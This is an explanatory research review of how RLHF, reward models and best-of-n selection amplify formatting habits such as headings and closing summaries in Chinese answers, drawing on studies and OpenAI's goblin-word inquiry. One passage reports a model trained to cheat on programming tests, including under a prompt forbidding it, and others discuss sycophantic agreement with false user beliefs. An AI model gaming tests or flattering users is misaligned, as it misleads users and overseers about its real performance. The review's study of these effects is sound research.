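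Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, drop the assumption that all answers of one kind get the same reward. They study sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief, but their main formulas apply to any feature that an answer can have. With β defined as above (the paper uses the letter for its inverse), the formula for a feature such as a closing summary is

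- change in share = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the starting share, m₁ is the average of e^(reward/β) among the model's original answers with the feature, m₀ is the same average among those without it, and Z is the average over all of the original answers. If plain answers have a reward of 0 and templated ones 0.20, then m₁ is 7.4, m₀ is 1 and Z is 2.9. The change is about 0.46, which raises the share from 30% to 76%, as before.

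The formula shows that a template can become a habit even if raters don't like it, as long as it tends to occur with something they do like. For example, if a model's more thorough answers also tend to have headings, rewarding thoroughness will produce more headings.

A template can also become more common even if its average reward is lower, so a developer who checked only the averages could be misled. Suppose 30% of answers are templated. Every plain answer has a reward of 0.1, while nine in ten templated answers have 0 and the tenth has 0.5, for an average of 0.05. With β = 1, the templated share falls to 29%, but with β = 0.1 it rises to 71%, because strong optimization mainly increases the share of the few answers with the highest rewards.

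Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap to the raters. Only comparisons between an answer with the feature and one without it can create the gap, and a strong preference against the feature in a few of these pairs can outweigh a slight preference for it in many. For example, raters might choose the template 55% of the time in nine out of ten such pairs, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because the user had asked for a one-word reply. The log-odds would average −0.11, so the reward model would favour plain answers on average.

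To test the theory, the researchers took questions from English datasets such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added a user's mistaken belief to each. They generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several answers, agreement became more common on these prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The 30–40% figure measures agreement in English, and there is no reason to expect the same figure for headings in Chinese.

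The reward gap for a template probably varies with the question. Suppose half the questions ask how to do something and half ask for a quick fact, and raters choose the template 70% of the time for how-to questions but 40% of the time for quick facts. If the reward model learned both preferences, training with β = 0.1 would produce the template in nearly all how-to answers and under 1% of quick-fact answers, which is roughly what the raters wanted. If it learned only the overall average of 55%, the template would appear in 76% of answers to both kinds of question. A format that suits some questions could therefore become a habit because the reward model didn't learn which questions it suits.

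### Choosing the best of several answers

In *best-of-n selection*, the model writes n answers to the same question and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. If a templated answer always scores higher than a plain one, the result is plain only when all n answers are plain. With a 30% starting share, four answers give

- 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%

and sixteen give 99.7%. The size of the gap doesn't matter if the answers are otherwise equal, because an advantage of 0.001 wins as surely as one of 0.20. If the answers also differ a lot in quality, though, the template decides only the close cases, and its share rises less.

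If people chose among the same answers, the effect would be much smaller. Picking one of four according to the Bradley–Terry rewards, they would still often choose a plain answer, so a 55% preference would raise the template's share from 30% to only 33%. A reward model gives the same answers the same scores every time, so always taking the highest-scoring answer turns the raters' weak tendency into a consistent choice.

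*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the answer selected from n candidates can beat an ordinary answer from the same model at most n/(n+1) of the time, which is 80% for four candidates. It also shows that a common formula for the KL divergence, ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, gives only an upper limit. For four candidates the limit is 0.64. If the template is all that affects the choice, the actual divergence is 0.45, even when the template's share of answers rises from under a third to over three-quarters. A developer who tracks only the total divergence could therefore miss a large change in one habit.

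### When outputs become training data

Selection can also happen over several generations of a model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the image generator Midjourney. It offers four versions of a picture, the user enlarges one, and only the enlarged version enters a public dataset that others can train on. A model trained on such data learns what users like without being given a reward.

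Ferbach and colleagues prove that if people choose from a very large number of candidates each time, t rounds of selection and retraining have the same effect as reward training with β = 1/t. In the running example, each round multiplies the template's odds by 1.22, so its share is 34% after one round, 76% after ten and 96% after twenty. The share rises more slowly with fewer candidates.

Keeping the original data in training can stop this increase. If half the training data in every round consisted of the original answers, 30% of them templated, the templated share would level off at about 35%. This protection weakens if a developer keeps replacing the original answers with newer web pages that contain more AI-written text.

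Users' tastes may also shift toward what a model shows them, as Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. If each new model learns only from selected outputs, a format that starts out common and well liked can take over completely. With enough fixed reference data, the model and its users settle into the same mix wherever they start. The researchers tested this on image generators and on GPT-2, an old language model, using English news. Their assumption about taste may not hold for the Chinese template, since many Chinese readers seem to have grown tired of it.

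*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proposes alternating between conflicting preferences. In the simplest version of the running example, one round would multiply the template's odds by 1.22 and the next would divide them by 1.22, so neither format would take over.

### How OpenAI traced its goblins to a reward

The best-documented case of a reward spreading a verbal habit is ChatGPT's use of goblins and gremlins in metaphors, which OpenAI explains in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it sounded overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked colleagues to include the two words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

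The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, especially for users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. PC Gamer reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under "Quirky" and 265% under "Friendly", and fell under "Efficient" and "Professional".

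The instructions for Nerdy asked for playful language, which could explain some of the goblins, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them. It used its coding assistant, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for outputs with either word.

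Playful answers may have contained more goblins, so the audit doesn't show that the words themselves were rewarded. By Shapira and colleagues' formula, a correlation between the words and the reward would be enough to make them more common. A modest preference could also have been enough. A rise of 3,881% is about fortyfold, and with β = 0.1, a 59% preference would multiply a rare word's odds by forty. OpenAI hasn't published its β or the size of the reward difference, so this calculation shows only what is possible.

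The habit also spread beyond Nerdy. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. OpenAI describes a feedback loop. Playful answers earn more reward, and some of them mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Developers reuse some of its outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to mention them. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

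OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction against them to Codex. The goblins in the fine-tuning data may explain the increase, but OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 had also trained with the faulty reward.

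OpenAI's inquiry shows that a reward for one quality can favour an unrelated habit in a widely used assistant, and provides good evidence that the habit can then spread to other settings. It is less useful as a test of the 55% example, because OpenAI doesn't say whether human comparisons produced the Nerdy reward and didn't report training a second copy of the model without it. OpenAI also didn't examine headings, closing summaries or Chinese answers. An unneeded 总之 is easier to overlook than the few odd words OpenAI could search for.

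Developers' checks can miss other habits too. Wu and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of a 2025 update that made GPT-4o too ready to validate users. The company's standard evaluations and preference signals missed the problem, and it had to withdraw the update. Wu and colleagues also warn that user complaints can't show which part of training caused a habit. Chinese users who complain about 首先 and 其次 can't compare the rewards given to outputs in training, which OpenAI could do for its own model.

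### Why some habits spread further than others

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), Zhao, Wu and colleagues deliberately taught the goblin habit to Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used example answers instead of rewards, and varied the system prompt, the instruction that precedes the user's question. When they trained Llama under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under others. For Qwen, the figures were 56.0% and 39.4%. Across four habits, including goblins, the habit tended to stay more confined to the training prompt when that prompt gave the model a more unusual persona. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

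The researchers also limited the habit's spread to other prompts by adding a penalty for changing the model's behaviour when it had no system prompt. Mentions under other prompts fell to 6.1% for Llama and 4.5% for Qwen, but the habit remained at least as common under the training prompt.

Zhao and colleagues saw a similar spread with rewards, though of cheating on programming tests rather than style. They trained Qwen under a prompt for programmers with a reward it could earn without solving the problem. After training, the model cheated in 49.8% of answers under that prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating.

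A template that a model learns as an ordinary helpful assistant might therefore spread more widely than one it learns while playing an unusual character. But these experiments varied the system prompt, not the language, so they don't show whether a layout rewarded mainly in English would spread to Chinese answers.

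## Do the people and models who rate Chinese answers prefer the template?

The 55% preference in the calculations above was hypothetical. The closest measured figure is 52.4%, for people choosing between English scientific abstracts, and it concerns vocabulary, not layout. Chinese preference data mostly show which of several complete answers was preferred, so they can't separate a preference for 首先 or bold headings from a preference for better content. In the largest Chinese dataset described here, the raters were models, not people.

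### Who did the rating?

*CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) records the choices of Chinese annotators in unusual detail. The researchers, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the company Xiaohongshu, collected 1,346 instructions from real users and 1,146 prompts from public datasets. They gathered five answers to each from models such as Qwen2, GLM-4 and GPT-4. Annotators compared the answers in five overlapping groups of three, with different people judging different groups. When the verdicts formed a loop, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, a program treated the three answers as tied.

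These rankings became a benchmark for reward models. The researchers also had people and GPT-4o label separate training data, and checked how often reward models trained on each kind of label agreed with the benchmark:

| Source of training labels | Comparisons | Agreement, public prompts | Agreement, user instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 37,618 | 85.2% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o | 332,370 | 77.8% | 74.3% |

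GPT-4o supplied almost nine times as many labels as the human annotators, but the model trained on its labels did worse than the one trained on theirs. Wen and colleagues conclude that AI-generated labels don't fully capture human preferences. However, the comparison favours the human labels, because annotators followed the same procedure for the training data and the benchmark. The annotators were also 29 professionals with bachelor's degrees working from written guidelines, so their preferences may differ from those of ordinary users.

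The answers GPT-4o preferred averaged 458 characters, 16% more than the 394 for those it rejected. In the human-labelled training data, the difference was under 2%, and in the benchmark, the answers people preferred were slightly shorter than the rejected ones. The prompts weren't all the same, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But headings and a summary make an answer longer, so a template that adds them would probably have gained more from GPT-4o's labels than from people's.

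*COIG-P* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses no human labels. It contains about a million pairs of answers to 92,784 Chinese questions, many of them from Zhihu and two Baidu sites. Fifteen models wrote the answers, and eight of them also judged them: Claude 3.5, DeepSeek-V2, Doubao-Pro, GLM-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Qwen2-72B and Moonshot. The judges scored each answer from 1 to 10, and the researchers kept pairs whose scores differed by more than two points.

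Two postgraduates checked 240 of the pairs and approved about 91%, including 38 of the 40 from everyday chat. This support is weaker than it sounds because the students had to say whether the "chosen" answer was better than the "rejected" one, so they apparently knew which had won. The two-point rule had also removed the close cases, where a slight preference for a format would matter most.

One published pair shows how the template can get into such data. The user asks the model to play Ghost, a criminal who speaks bluntly, and to explain how he keeps his team loyal during a bank robbery. The chosen answer opens with a general remark about loyalty, goes through six bold numbered headings, and ends with a sentence beginning 通过以上措施 ("through the above measures") that repeats the question. It doesn't sound like a criminal talking, but the rejected answer is a rambling commentary that is mostly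 out of character, so the judges had good reason to prefer the chosen one. A model trained on the pair could still learn to use the headings as well as to be coherent.

If a model used more headings after training on *COIG-P*, the taste of Chinese annotators would be a poor explanation, because eight language models judged the answers. Those judges had probably learned from human preferences during their own training, so the data may indirectly reflect some human taste, but the people could have been rating English answers. *COIG-P* reports that several models improved by 2% to 12% on AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark, after direct preference optimization on the data. These gains also depend on a model's judgment, because GPT-4o, one of the eight judges, graded the benchmark.

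*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from NVIDIA, also contains human ratings of Chinese answers. About 2,400 (30.2%) of the 8,063 comparisons in its multilingual part are in Chinese. Fluent speakers chose between the answers and briefly explained each choice in English, so a researcher could check how often they mentioned structure or repetition. All of the answers came from Western companies' models, such as Gemma and Mistral, so the data can't show how raters respond to the style of Qwen or DeepSeek.

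Both human-labelled projects also remove disagreement. Wang and colleagues collected three to five ratings of each pair, kept the three that agreed most, and discarded the pair if even those were far apart. In *CHEEMS*, annotators who disagreed had to follow the guidelines rather than their personal judgement. This is sensible quality control, but a 55% preference means raters are almost evenly split. If three raters each have a 55% chance of choosing the template, it wins their majority vote 57.5% of the time, and the data no longer show how many of them chose the other answer.

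### What the instructions reward

Raters might favour the template because they are instructed to reward something like it. Besides *CHEEMS* and *COIG-P*, one Chinese developer has described its rating criteria in some detail. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) explains how Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University trained the assistant ChatGLM on 221,866 human comparisons. The table summarises the relevant instructions.

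| Instructions | Structure | Completeness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues: people | Logical consistency | Meets every requirement | Not mentioned |
| Wen and colleagues: people | Clear structure | Follows the user's requirements | No excessive or redundant information |
| Wen and colleagues: GPT-4o, language tasks | Clear hierarchy | Meets the user's basic needs | Not mentioned |
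| Wen and colleagues: GPT-4o, knowledge questions | Concise structure | Meets the user's basic needs | Concise language |
| *COIG-P*: eight models, chat | Clear and coherent | Covers every requirement, exhaustively | Not mentioned |

None of these instructions requires 首先 or a final paragraph beginning with 总之. An annotator who followed the *CHEEMS* guidelines strictly would mark down a closing summary as redundant. But a model told to look for 层次分明 (clearly distinguished levels) could easily treat headings as evidence of such levels. The *COIG-P* scale gives 7 or 8 to a chat answer that is correct, very helpful and very clear, and reserves 9 and 10 for one that is also 详尽 (exhaustive). The short coffee answer might therefore get an 8 because it leaves out the section on individual differences, even if readers wouldn't miss it.

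Instructions don't fully control the judgement either. *CHEEMS* instructed GPT-4o not to let length affect its decision, but the answers it preferred were still 16% longer. Some of those answers may simply have been better.

Hou and colleagues say that people tend to prefer "longer, well-structured responses", and call this a bias in the preference data. They don't report a measurement, but their account shows that the developer of a Chinese assistant saw the problem in 2024. To correct for length, they grouped pairs by how much the two answers differed in length, then balanced each group so that the longer answer won as often as it lost. A reward model trained on the balanced data should be less likely to favour an answer just because it is longer. But the correction doesn't stop the model from favouring headings when two answers are equally long and only one has them. The developers also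 filtered out very short prompts, which may have removed many of the questions that a sentence or two could answer.

Lambert notes that verbosity and formatting habits can enter preference data through tendencies that the labelling criteria don't cover. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes how this might happen. Raters interpret broad words such as "helpful" differently, and if an answer has both strengths and weaknesses, they may judge it by whichever stands out. Under time pressure, they may rely on superficial features. Routine factual questions are a particular problem because raters may have no real preference between two adequate answers but still have to choose one. The coffee question is one of these, and a hurried rater would see the headings first.

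Rushing is less likely to explain the *CHEEMS* results, because the annotators completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or about twelve minutes each.

### Do raters like the words that models overuse?

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested directly for a slight human preference, in English. They first had the base and Instruct versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts. The Instruct version, which had gone through supervised fine-tuning and preference training, used "firstly" 119 times per million words and "secondly" 103 times, compared with 2.4 and 6.1 for the base version. These words are the English counterparts of 首先 and 其次. The comparison doesn't show which step of training was responsible for the difference.

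The researchers then asked whether people prefer texts with more of the words the Instruct version favours. They had it write many abstracts of about 100 words from the same keywords, and chose 30 pairs that were similar in length and content but differed greatly in how many of these words they contained. They left out abstracts with notorious AI words such as "delve". To imitate the workforce that often does such rating, they recruited 400 people from developing countries where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa. They excluded almost half for failing attention or speed checks or completing too little, which left 4,039 ratings.

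People chose the abstract with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant, but their main test treats all the ratings as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs and each pair had over 100 ratings. Their second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs, but the test they report compares the preference with 0% instead of 50%, the rate expected if people had no preference. The standard error in this second analysis works out at about 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 49% to 55.5%. The experiment suggests a slight preference, but no preference would also fit the data.

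Even if 52.4% is exactly right, it may not be enough to explain the increase in "firstly". By the formula in the account of reward training above, with β = 0.1, a preference of that size would multiply a rare feature's odds by about 2.6, but "firstly" became about 49 times as common. A β of about 0.025 would account for the increase, and so might a stronger preference for that word, which the experiment didn't test separately. The example answers used in fine-tuning could also have contained "firstly" already.

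The preference also seems to disappear when a word is too noticeable. In pairs where the abstract with more of the favoured words contained "nuanced", people chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time, against 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this after the fact and suggest that the word stood out to readers. If they are right, a Chinese rater who had learned to recognise 首先…其次…最后 as a sign of AI might start to prefer answers without it. However, the abstracts were in English, and the experiment didn't vary their layout.

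### A taste for the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a more general preference, which they call *typicality bias*. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have encountered before and to judge text that is easy to process as more truthful. Raters may therefore favour the more typical of two equally good answers.

The researchers tested this on HelpSteer, an English dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and used two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, to measure how predictable each answer was. The more predictable answer tended to be rated more helpful. When two answers differed by one standard deviation in predictability, the more predictable one was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely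 than the other to get the higher helpfulness rating.

This effect is larger than Juzek and Ward's, but it is a correlation. Matching the answers on correctness doesn't make them equally clear or complete, and predictable answers may often be better written. The researchers also didn't measure headings or connectives. A closing summary would probably score as highly predictable because it repeats words that have just appeared, but that doesn't mean people liked answers for having one.

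*Verbalized Sampling* also works out what such a bias would do in reward training. If answers are equally good apart from their typicality, the best solution raises each one's original probability to a power γ (gamma), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here

- γ = 1 + α/β

where α is the strength of the bias. The estimates of α for HelpSteer (0.57 and 0.65) don't fit directly into this formula, because they use average predictability per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. But a γ of 2 is enough to show how it works. If a base model gave a templated answer 60% of the time and a plain one 40%, training would change the shares to 69% and 31%. If the templated answer started at 30%, it would *fall* to about 16%. Unlike the direct preference for the template in the earlier calculations, typicality bias favours whatever is already common.

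The template could still go from a minority of answers to a majority if templated answers are more alike than plain ones. Suppose the model gives one templated answer 30% of the time and ten different plain answers 7% of the time each. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.09 for the template and 0.049 for all the plain answers together, so the template's share rises to 65%. Whether this happens in Chinese depends on how base models answer Chinese questions, which the study didn't test.

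If AI judges also preferred familiar text, datasets like *COIG-P* would pass that preference on to the models trained on them, even without human raters. *Verbalized Sampling* gives some reason to expect that AI judges do. It reports results for five base models on four English preference datasets, which were labelled by people, by GPT-4 or by a mixture of methods. The models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one between 52% and 62% of the time.

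On the other hand, preference training may not make the taste much stronger. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through training, as both writers and judges of short English stories. The trained models wrote more predictable stories than their base versions. But when they judged which of two stories was better, their estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by less than one percentage point. The data can't rule out growth of about five points for the pairs that differed most. Training did make the judges more sensitive to the stories' length and order. *COIG-P* avoids the problem of order because its judges scored one answer at a time, but length could still have influenced them. Its judges were mostly much larger models, and most of its questions didn't ask for stories.

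### The hundredth answer

The same person may prefer the template as a rater but complain about it as a user after reading many templated answers. Suppose the first templated answer someone reads has a reward 0.20 higher than a plain one, which corresponds to the 55% preference used earlier, and each templated answer they have already read reduces this advantage by 0.01. The advantage is gone by the twenty-first answer. At the hundredth, the templated answer's reward is 0.79 lower than the plain one's, and the reader would choose the template only 31% of the time.

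The 0.01 is invented, but the problem doesn't depend on its exact size. A comparison of two answers to one question measures roughly the first of these preferences. The reward model then applies it to every answer, because it has no information about how many similar answers the user has read. The assistant could therefore become tiresome even if every rater were honest and careful. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) similarly observes that the consequences of sameness in AI writing appear where many outputs accumulate.

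The professional annotators in *CHEEMS* read about 120 AI answers a day, counting three for each comparison, so some of them may well have grown tired of 总之. Their labels could reflect this only when they compared a templated answer with a plain one. Raters get few chances to reject the template once nearly all answers use it. If 30% of answers are templated, 42% of randomly chosen pairs contain one answer of each kind, but if 95% are templated, under 10% do.

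The psychology behind typicality bias holds that people like what they have seen before, which seems to predict the opposite of fatigue. Both effects could occur if readers like a familiar structure at first and find it annoying later, or if they like it until they learn to associate it with AI. The result for "nuanced" is weak evidence for the second possibility.

Structure helps people scan long answers and answers to questions with several separate parts. That argument for the template is less convincing for an answer of about 440 characters, the average length of the preferred answers in *CHEEMS*, which most people can read in a minute or two. Headings also help a rater who is comparing three answers find the same point in each, whereas a user has only one answer and usually wants to know what to do. Part of the apparent preference for structure could therefore come from comparing answers,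 although none of these studies tested that.

Reading order could matter too. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where the public compares AI models, warns that the beginning of an answer can influence the choice too much. This would help a confident opening or an early heading, but hardly a closing summary. If Chinese raters turned out to like the summary as much as the headings, a quick look at the first few lines couldn't explain why they like the summary.

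None of the Chinese datasets discussed here isolates the connective scaffold or the closing summary, because their annotators compared complete answers from different models, which also differed in facts, length and tone. *compar:IA* reports the same difficulty separating style from what users really want in its French data.

A direct test would start with plain Chinese answers and make three versions of each: one with 首先, 其次 and 最后 added, one with headings, and one with a closing summary. Chinese readers would compare each version with the plain answer. Because a summary makes the answer longer, that version would also need a control, such as the plain answer with an equally long paragraph of relevant detail. About 780 independent comparisons would usually be enough to detect a 55% preference, but detecting a 52.4% preference would take about 3,400.

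To measure fatigue, the researchers would also have to give some people templated answers and others plain answers to their ordinary questions for several weeks. They would ask both groups to choose between the two formats at the start and again at the end.

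## Do reward models favour the template more than people do?

In English, reward models often score answers with bold text and lists above plain versions of the same answers. But when one team also showed people such pairs, people favoured lists about as much as the reward models did. It was clearer that the reward models favoured jargon and vague claims more than people did. There is less evidence for Chinese. It covers answer length, the quality of creative writing, and the habit of ending an answer with praise for the answer itself, which resembles the closing summary.

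### What counts as an excess

To test whether a preference for the template is an artifact of the reward model, a researcher compares the model's scores with people's choices, ideally on two versions of one answer that differ only in format. *RewardExplainer* (2026), which describes a method for explaining reward models' scores, similarly keeps a feature as a possible bias only if the model's scores contradicted a clear human preference and a test that changes the feature in both directions supports its effect on the score.

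If a reward model favours the template even moderately more than people do, training can make the template far more common. Suppose people choose the templated version 55% of the time, which corresponds to the reward gap of 0.20 used earlier, but the reward model's scores imply 75%, a gap of ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. With β = 0.1, reward training would raise a template that starts in 1% of answers to 99.8%, compared with 7% for the smaller gap.

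The 75% here is a probability calculated from the scores, not the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the template higher. A reward model that had learned the 55% preference perfectly would score the templated version 0.20 higher in every pair, so it would rank the template first 100% of the time. The comparison of 52% with 80% in the first account of artifacts above is therefore valid only if the 80% is also a probability calculated from scores. Most studies report simple counts, which show what a reward model favours but not how strongly.

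### Bold text and lists

*From Lists to Emojis* (2025), by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, a different team from the one behind *Verbalized Sampling*, is the most detailed study of format bias covered here. The work is in English, though some of the answers came from Chinese companies' models. The researchers first counted formats in existing preference data, including about 50,000 choices by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, and about 170,000 choices by GPT-4 in the benchmark AlpacaEval.

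| Who chose | Lists: preferred answers | Lists: other answers | Bold: preferred answers | Bold: other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Chatbot Arena) | 38.8% | 31.7% | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4 (AlpacaEval) | 61.7% | 50.0% | 42.8% | 16.8% |

These figures are shares of answers, not the rates at which formatted answers won. They can be roughly converted to win rates by assuming that one answer's format is unrelated to the other's. On that assumption, when only one answer had a list, people chose it about 58% of the time and GPT-4 about 62%. When only one had bold text, people chose it about 63% of the time and GPT-4 about 79%. GPT-4 therefore seems to have favoured bold text more than people did, but it judged different answers to different questions, and the preferred answers were also longer in both datasets.

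For a controlled test, the researchers collected answers that contained a format and made a second version of each with the format removed, producing 200 pairs for each format. They had GPT-4 and six openly available preference models choose between the two versions. The table shows how often each model favoured the formatted one, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Model | Bold | Lists |
|---|---|---|
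| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% |
| Pairwise model (Llama 3 8B) | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% |
| Zephyr Beta | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% |

The paper's own breakdown of wins and ties gives different list figures for two of these models, 71% for GPT-4 Turbo and 82% for Zephyr. Six of the seven models strongly favoured bold text. ArmoRM favoured bold text but not lists. Correcting other biases doesn't necessarily reduce the preference for lists. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX that its developers retrained to remove several known biases, favoured lists more often than the original did.

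In a few cases, formatting reversed GPT-4's ranking. One question asked for the length of the shadow of a 60-metre building when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Two answers gave the correct length, and GPT-4 preferred the slightly more rigorous one. When the researchers added bold text to the other answer, GPT-4 preferred that one.

Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the unbiased result because the two versions have the same content. That standard is reasonable for judging content, but showing that the models' preference is an artifact requires comparing their choices with people's, and nobody showed these 200 pairs to people. If readers find bold text helpful, some of the models' preference for it is accurate.

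### A hundred examples can be enough

A preference dataset may contain few clean comparisons between formatted and plain answers. To test how much a few such comparisons can matter, the researchers took 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, and removed those containing the format they were studying. They then added a small number of pairs in which the formatted version of an answer always beat the plain one, and trained a reward model on the mixture.

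Without the added pairs, the reward model favoured lists 51% of the time. Adding 0.14% (about 100 pairs) raised this to 71.5%, and adding 0.70% raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, the same two additions raised the rate from 57.5% to 61% and 88%. The added pairs had an unusually strong effect because they were consistent with one another and almost nothing in the rest of the data contradicted them. Real raters would disagree with one another, so the experiment shows how easily a reward model can learn a format bias, but not how often this happens by accident.

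The researchers next used a reward model with both biases to pick the best of several answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct. As the number of candidates increased from 1 to 256, the share of chosen answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares would have approached 100% if format had decided every choice, so quality, or something else the reward model scored, evidently mattered more in most cases.

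Training had a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues started from a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B that rarely used bold text, and trained it with the biased reward model in three ways. In ordinary ("offline") direct preference optimization, the model learned from one batch of scored answers. In iterative training, it learned from a third of the prompts at a time and wrote new answers for each round. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reward model scored new answers throughout training. The table also includes two models that other groups trained from the same starting point with their own reward models.

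| Model | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline preference optimization | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Iterative preference optimization | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Other group, iterative (RLHFlow) | 41.5% | 48.7% |
| Other group, PPO (OpenRLHF) | 7.9% | 57.4% |

After its first round, on 20,000 prompts, the iterative model was already about as biased as the offline model was after 60,000, and later rounds added more bias. A model that keeps writing new answers can produce more of whatever scored well in the last round. The researchers also reset the starting point for the drift penalty at each round, so the model could drift further in total than the penalty would otherwise allow.

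The last two rows may be more relevant to commercial assistants, because nobody had planted a bias in those reward models. Lists still became about twice as common, and bold text went from almost nothing to 8% in one model and 42% in the other. These increases could reflect what people like, an artifact, or both.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. Deleting every pair that contained bold text or lists brought the reward model's preference for each close to 50%, but it discarded 57% of the data, and accuracy on a set of hard chat comparisons fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. A better method was to train the reward model to give separate scores for quality and format, while discouraging any correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting. The preference for lists fell from 92.5% to 53%, and accuracy on the hard comparisons was 72.8%. They don't report training an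 assistant with the corrected reward model, so its effect on actual answers is unknown.

### People liked the lists too

The missing human comparison comes from Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They tested five features of English answers: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they made 100 pairs of answers in which one answer had more of the feature than the other. To test structure, for example, they turned a sentence saying that exercise improves heart health, bones and mood into a numbered list of the same three benefits.

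A language model made these changes, and any rewriting can alter an answer in unintended ways. To offset this, the researchers rewrote the answer a second time to remove the feature, then compared the two rewritten versions. Three people and three commercial assistants judged each pair, and four reward models scored it.

The reward models scored the more structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, and Bharadwaj and colleagues report that people favoured the structured versions about as often. The reward models contradicted the human majority in only about 15% of the structure pairs, the lowest figure for any of the five features. For lists in English, then, human taste may be enough to explain the reward models' preference.

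The human figure may not reflect what ordinary users want. The instructions asked participants to pay close attention to "the content and formatting" and to justify each choice, which may have made them notice lists more. All of them had passed a test for AI-related work, and each judged at most three pairs per feature, too few to grow tired of a format.

The reward models did worse on length. They scored the wordier version higher in 60.1% of pairs, and the paper calls their disagreement with people substantial. For jargon and vagueness, their scores contradicted the human majority in more than half of the pairs.

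Over all five features, the average disagreement was 39.4%, but not all of this is error. If people prefer a feature 55% of the time, a majority of three people will favour it only 57.5% of the time, so a reward model that correctly favoured it every time would still disagree with the majority in 42.5% of pairs. Random variation in the votes can't explain disagreement above 50%, because at that level the reward models usually favoured what most people rejected.

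The commercial assistants (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) differed most from people on length and vagueness. This matters for Chinese because *COIG-P* used AI judges in place of people. A closing summary is like the padded answers in this test in that it adds length without adding information. But the researchers padded answers throughout, sometimes with technical wording, and never tested a summary on its own.

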